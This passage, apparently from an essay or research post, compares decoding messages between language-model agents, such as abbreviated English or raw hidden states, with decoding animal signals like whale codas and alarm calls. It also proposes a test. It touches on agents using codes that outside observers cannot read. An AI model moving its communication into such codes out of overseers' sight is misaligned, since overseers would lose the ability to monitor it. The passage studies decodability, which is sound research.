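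This contrast is weaker for agents in wide use. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, and all of them would use the same trained channel until the company updates it. They would form a population too, though an update might change its whole code overnight. Anyone with the agents' logs can also see their actions, but an eavesdropper who has only the messages can't see what the agents do next, while a biologist with binoculars can watch what animals do after a signal.

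Which is easier therefore depends on the messages and on who is decoding them. Messages between language-model agents, whether abbreviated English or raw hidden states, are probably much easier to decode than whale calls, even for an outsider, because the agents and the decoder's own model were both trained on so much human text. But an outsider trying to decode an invented code from an unknown system, with no logs and no way to replay anything, may have less evidence than someone observing monkeys.

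No one appears to have directly tested whether agent codes are easier to decode than animal signals. A test could apply the same unpaired method to equal amounts of agent messages and animal signals. Alarm calls with known meanings would suit this better than whale codas, whose translations nobody could grade because nobody knows the correct ones. The agent code would need to have equally few signals, and the researchers would have to do without replay, internal states and labeled inputs. If the agent code still proved much easier to decode, they could repeat the test with agents whose representations differ more from the decoder's, to see whether the advantage shrinks.
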